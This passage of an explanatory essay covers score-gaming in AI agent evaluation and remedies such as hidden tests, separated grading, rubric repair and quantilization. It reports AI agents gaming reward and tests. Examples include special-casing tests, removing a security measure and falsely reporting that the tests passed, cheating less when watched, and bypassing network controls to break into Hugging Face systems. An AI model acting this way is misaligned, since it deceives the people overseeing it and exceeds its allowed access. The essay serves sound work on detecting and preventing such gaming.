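Several effects can occur in the same set of deliverables, and an average can hide this. Suppose 12 of the 16 winning reports have a quality of 73, the level expected from noise alone, and the other four are fakes with a quality of 1. The average is 55, which is also what it would be if every report were moderately below the expected level, at 55. The investigator should look at the individual marks before choosing one diagnosis for all the reports.

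A held-out check can share errors with the visible one, especially if the same language model applies both. Suppose errors that the judge repeats on the second rubric account for half of its noise variance. The winners' expected held-out score is then 60 + 0.75 × 26, or 79.5, although their quality is still 73. The extra 6.5 points are luck, but they look like a failure of this type of criterion. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that reusing items or a judge can create false agreement in this way. They add that a disagreement may come from noise in the second measurement, so they recommend repeating that measurement.

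Polished writing can mislead experts too. If it leads them to overrate the winning reports by 18 points, their marks will average 73 and the procedure will wrongly indicate a regressional effect. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness in a small language-model judge, which passed 17.3% of failed customer-service sessions under a generic rubric. A rubric developed from sessions with known outcomes reduced this to 11.5%, a difference of only three sessions. Experts are harder to mislead if they check results, for example by looking up a report's figures in the original data.

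Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet cheated far less when told that somebody would review or record the session. An investigator who announces an audit may therefore find little gaming and wrongly conclude that earlier gaps had another cause. Hiding the criterion can also make an agent suspect a test, particularly if the agent can normally see it. Where possible, the comparison should use real jobs with the usual instructions.

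Even a clear result supports only a limited conclusion. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the four Goodhart categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models. They argue that the taxonomy helps investigators formulate tests but does not establish that a particular mechanism caused a failure. If the difference in behaviour disappeared after controlling for misunderstood prompts, unfamiliar tasks or evaluator errors, they would also count that as evidence against an adversarial interpretation.

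Their survey distinguishes four levels of evidence. A symptom is an observation such as an unexplained gap, and an association links it to repeated selection. An intervention changes a suspected cause and measures the effect on both score and quality. A mechanistic account explains how the change had its effect and survives tests of rival explanations. They use causal language only for interventions and mechanistic accounts. The expert marks and the held-out check provide only symptoms and associations. Hiding the criterion is an intervention if the agent, task and selection method stay the same.

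## Remedies for each diagnosis

The remedies for the three effects can conflict. If the gap between score and quality is only noise, the client should keep choosing the top-scoring draft, but if the effect is extremal, the client may need to avoid that draft.

### Regressional: keep the top scorer and discount its score

The shrinkage rule lowers the winner's score, from 86 to 73 in the market-report example. Applying it takes no extra work, but it requires knowing how reliable the scores are and the average score of the agent's ordinary drafts.

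Averaging several independent gradings of each draft shrinks the gap between the winning draft's score and its true quality. Suppose the client can afford 80 gradings. If the agent writes 80 drafts and the judge grades each once, the winner scores about 94, but its true quality is about 77. If the agent writes 20 drafts and the judge grades each four times, the winner scores about 81, and its true quality is also about 77. The second plan needs a quarter as many drafts and reduces the gap from 17 points to 4.

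To find out how good the winner is, the client should use a fresh grade, one that played no part in choosing it. This grade averages 73 here, and it works even if the agent chose privately among its drafts and the client doesn't know how many there were. If the client knows the reliability and the mean, combining the fresh grade with the discounted score is more accurate than using either alone. The discounted score has a standard error of 7.1 points and the fresh grade has one of 10, so the discounted score should get twice the weight, which gives the combined estimate a standard error of 5.8. But if the client rejects every winner with a disappointing fresh grade and orders another, the fresh grade becomes a selection criterion, and lucky errors will tend to inflate it too.

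### Checks written by agents

For software, an independent check usually means new tests, and the easiest way to get them is to ask another agent. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such tests are. In each of 291 tasks from 13 real software projects, an agent received one written requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation. It then wrote checks and the situations in which to apply them. The benchmark ran the checks on a program that broke the requirement in a way the project's own tests had missed, and on at least two programs that satisfied it.

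The four agents missed the violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected correct work on 15% to 27%. No agent got everything right on more than 63% of the tasks. The false rejections came from checks for things the requirement did not include, often because the agent had copied details of the reference implementation.

That habit matters when the code the agent sees is wrong. On 100 of the tasks, the benchmark also gave the agents the faulty program as a reference, without saying whether it was correct. Claude Opus 5 then caught the violation on 33% of tasks, down from 66% without the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol still caught 78%, but it rejected the correct original program on 29% of tasks, up from 4%. An agent that writes tests while looking at the code may therefore repeat the code's errors, so those tests are not an independent second measure. Whoever writes the tests should work from the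 requirements and, where possible, not see the code.

### Extremal: recalibrate on the agent's best-scoring work

When work has moved outside the calibrated region, the client has to check again how scores relate to quality, this time on the new kind of work. Experts mark a sample of the agent's highest-scoring deliverables, and the client revises any criteria that gave credit for features that didn't improve the work. For example, marking a few reports with 400 sources would quickly show that the rubric should stop giving credit for more sources past some number. This takes expert time, and the client has to repeat it because each correction leads the agent to a new kind of work.

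Two recent methods automate parts of this for rubrics used in training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that gets full marks but has a serious defect, a judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method and 72.8% when the constructed answers did not have to exploit the rubric.

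*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the model's own answers to revise the rubric during training. Fan and Yoon also found that graders often give credit for missing content. When they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted the content it required, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. Their method therefore gives credit for each criterion only to the extent that the required content is present and supported. Compared with training against a fixed judge, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points.

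### Criteria for what should be absent

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for including something, so an obvious remedy is to add criteria for what an answer should not contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this remedy together with a change in how points are combined. Under the usual weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with unrequested advice.

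The proposed *protocol-level rubric* sorts a checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangers, ordering tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and does not trigger the group's *failure clause*, for example by delaying urgent care. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and an answer meets all of them except the one that requires advice to call an ambulance. A weighted sum gives it 9 out of 10. If the missed criterion belongs to a group of four, the answer loses all four points and gets 6.

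In the experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on medical questions. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
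| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Full protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Most of the improvement came from grouping the criteria instead of adding them up individually. This alone, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria cannot fully explain the failure that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs, but they did change the incentive. Inserting a needless high-risk test into an answer raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points and lowered the protocol-level reward by 5.8.

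Even the best version left the model far below its untrained level of appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so padding still raises the score, and the answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Limiting length was no substitute for grouping, because it made the weighted-sum model's answers 42% shorter but left their appropriateness at 27.1. Grouping also does worse where breadth is the aim. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the protocol-level model scored 61.1 and the weighted-sum model 62.9.

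### Dropping criteria at random, or stopping earlier

If a criterion earns credit at every training step, a model can learn a template that satisfies it on every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single shortcut reliably earns credit. Training scores all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, which keeps them comparable, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The change needs no extra grading.

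Researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. In medicine, with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for that model.

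| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best checkpoint | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers scored 27.0, also worse than making no change. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this reweighting concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

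Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects at every model size.

The results in the table are also good evidence for stopping earlier. In science, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with 50% dropout. The best of 30 checkpoints is partly a lucky one, but luck is unlikely to account for ten points. Stopping at the right time requires a trustworthy signal that the score has peaked, and dropout is most useful when there isn't one. The stronger judge could provide that signal, but it costs about twenty times as much per word as the cheap one. Mahmoud and colleagues instead compare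 the model's answer probabilities with and without the rubric, which requires no outside judge. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference panel's score.

### Quantilization: a random choice among good options

Stopping earlier limits selection pressure during training. *Quantilization* limits it when someone chooses among finished attempts. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in 2015 for powerful AI systems whose stated goals leave something out. The procedure has three steps:

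1. Start from a distribution of ordinary options, such as the drafts an agent normally writes.
2. Rank the options by score and keep the top fraction q.
3. Pick one of those at random.

With q = 0.1, the client picks at random from the top 10% of drafts. No draft can become more than ten times as likely as it was in ordinary work, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary draft, whereas always picking the highest-scoring draft has no such limit.

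Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains invented figures that earn it the highest possible score. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts will then pick a fabricated one 9.5% of the time, and with 1,000 drafts this rises to 63%. If the agent instead picks at random from the top-scoring tenth, it will pick a fabricated draft 1% of the time, however many drafts it writes.

This protection sacrifices some quality. In the market-report example, a random draft from the top tenth is worth about 72, while the best of 100 is worth about 78. If a fabricated report is worthless, the expected values are almost equal, at about 72 for quantilization and 70 for taking the best. If it does harm equivalent to −500 points, they are about 67 and 23. Quantilization is therefore useful against rare and serious failures, but it lowers quality needlessly when the only problem is noise.

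Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the guarantee holds. Let k be the average amount by which the score overrates ordinary work. If the things the score leaves out can only lower quality, then

expected quality ≥ expected score − k/q

With k = 2 points and q = 0.1, the chosen draft is on average at most 20 points worse than its score. If the omitted considerations can also raise quality without limit, the guarantee fails.

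Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games. In all three, they achieved more of the designer's real goal than agents that maximized the stated score. They did clearly better than plain imitation of human players in one game and somewhat worse in the other two.

The method also depends on most of the ordinary work being sound. If an agent games its tests in 30% of its attempts and those attempts score highest, the top tenth is all gamed work. MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A client who delegates every day is in a similar position, because a 1% risk of fabrication per report gives a 63% chance of at least one fabricated report in 100.

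Some variants are less abrupt. *Soft best-of-n*, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses, gives higher-scoring attempts a greater chance of selection, with a setting that ranges from nearly random choice to always taking the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to robots choosing among 75 candidate actions, so that no single overestimated score decides what the robot does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer unlike the model's typical ones. This targets extremal effects more directly, since it lowers the scores of work outside the calibrated region and leaves familiar work alone, but it can also penalise excellent work that is unusual.

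### Adversarial: hidden checks and a grader out of reach

Hiding the tests deprives an agent of much of the information it needs to aim at them. But it also lowered honest success in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, so a reasonable compromise is to publish every requirement with some example tests and hide other tests of the same requirements. Failures on the hidden tests must also not be reported to the agent while it revises its work, because it can learn something about the tests from each one.

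Hiding tests does not help if the agent's code can interfere with the grading. An evaluator usually has to run a program to grade it, and in many benchmarks the program runs in the same environment that reports the result. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system that separates running the program from grading it. The agent works in one environment, and its finished work runs in a fresh second one. A trusted component outside both holds the expected answers, sends in the test inputs and judges the outputs. Even if the agent's code takes over the second environment, it cannot copy the answers or change the verdict, because neither is kept there.

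Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. They also had adversarial agents attack the converted tasks with full access to the grading code but not to the answers. SplitBench blocked 75% of these attacks. None of the rest succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which separation cannot fix.

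### Contradictory tasks and permission to decline

Some agents cheat because nobody could pass the tests honestly. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a case in which the task told an agent to preserve a security measure, but a corrupted test could pass only if the measure was removed. The agent removed it and reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before the agent starts. One agent, which doesn't see the tests, translates the task description into a precise specification in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Another agent translates the tests separately. A third connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. The proof applies to the original task and tests only if the translations are faithful, and a manual audit found that 52 of 60 were.

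On SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, SpecGuard running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly cleared 8.1% of the contradictory tasks. The same model acting as a judge, with a majority vote over five opinions, wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard cleared fewer because it returned "inconclusive" on 34.9% of the contradictory tasks, which the judge never did. The two identified similar shares of the contradictions, 57.0% for SpecGuard and about 60% for the judge.

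Someone therefore has to decide what to do with the inconclusive tasks. Withholding them along with the definite conflicts catches about 92% of the contradictions but also withholds roughly 24% of sound tasks. Withholding only the definite conflicts lowers that share to 6.0%, compared with 2.3% for the judge. Of 22 contradictions that arose naturally in public projects, SpecGuard found nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. It also cannot detect a requirement missing from both the description and the tests, the kind of omission that led the key-value store to discard its data.

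A simpler measure is to let the agent say that a task cannot be done. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a set phrase asking for human help if they found an error in the task, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. These models date from 2025, but the result fits Ghosh's later finding that a plain request nearly stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 from special-casing tests. The measure probably works only while asking for help carries little penalty. If the client counts every request for help as a failure, the agent again has an incentive to fake a pass.

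### Can secrecy work against very capable agents?

Garrabrant, who proposed the taxonomy, suggested defending against adversarial effects by keeping measures secret, as an employer might not tell staff how it evaluates them. He doubted that this would work against AI systems far more intelligent than people. The only alternative he offered was to choose a measure so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary has no room to influence the result. He stressed that he did not consider this a good plan.

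There are already reasons to share the doubt, since an agent can infer a good deal about a hidden check from the task, its scores and its training. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw a rubric, yet it learned from the rewards alone what the rubrics overvalued. Agents may also go looking for the hidden check. Houlamy and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to search for material related to their tasks.

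Some kinds of check depend more on secrecy than others. SplitBench keeps only the expected answers and a random seed secret and assumes that the agent may know everything else. An evaluator testing a compiler can generate new test programs for every run, and knowing this only gives the agent a reason to write a real compiler. New questions don't protect a rubric for reports in the same way, because once an agent has worked out that the judge favours confident prose, it can use that knowledge on any question the same judge marks. Garrabrant's doubt therefore applies most strongly to work that people cannot test by running it.

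### What the wrong remedy costs

Averaging more judges reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Suppose polished writing leads every judge built on a certain model to overrate a report by 18 points, and each judge also has random error with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 25 such judges cuts the standard deviation to 2 points but leaves the 18-point bias, so the client becomes more confident in a wrong score. Using judges from different companies does not guarantee that a shared bias will disappear either. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three frontier models still preferred the padded answers when it applied the incomplete rubric.

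Discounting high scores fails badly when the work is gamed. If compilers average 50% on the visible tests and the scores have a reliability of 0.8, the shrinkage rule predicts that a compiler scoring 97% has a true score of about 88%. In SpecBench, a table of stored answers scored 97% on the visible tests and passed none of the hidden ones. Allowing fewer revisions might not have helped with some of the agents in Ghosh's experiment, because they wrote their special cases before running any tests.

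Hiding a rubric that measures the wrong thing does not fix it, because an agent can still learn from its scores what to pad. The client also loses any legitimate guidance the rubric gave.

Publishing a longer checklist helps an agent that overlooked a requirement, but an agent that games the checks can game the new ones too. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suites, the gap shrank on the database task and grew on the compiler task. A client who suspects gaming should put at least some of the new checks in the hidden set.

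Mistaking noise for cheating can lead a client to discard good work. If the judge gives the best of twenty drafts 86 and an expert then gives it 73, the client may conclude that the agent gamed the judge and throw away what is probably one of its best drafts. Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human patches that the projects had already merged, so anyone who treated every failed second review as gaming would accuse many honest contributors.

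False alarms do the most damage when real violations are rare. Suppose 10% of an agent's deliverables break a requirement, and the client rejects any that fail agent-written checks. Suppose also that the checks catch 74% of violations and wrongly reject 15% of sound work, the rates for one of the better agents in Zhong, Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Out of 1,000 deliverables, the checks would reject 74 bad ones and 135 good ones, so nearly two thirds of the rejected work would be sound. The true share may be lower, because the benchmark counted a false alarm if a check rejected any of several correct programs. Even so, a failed check is a reason to look at the work, but showing that the agent cheated takes further evidence.
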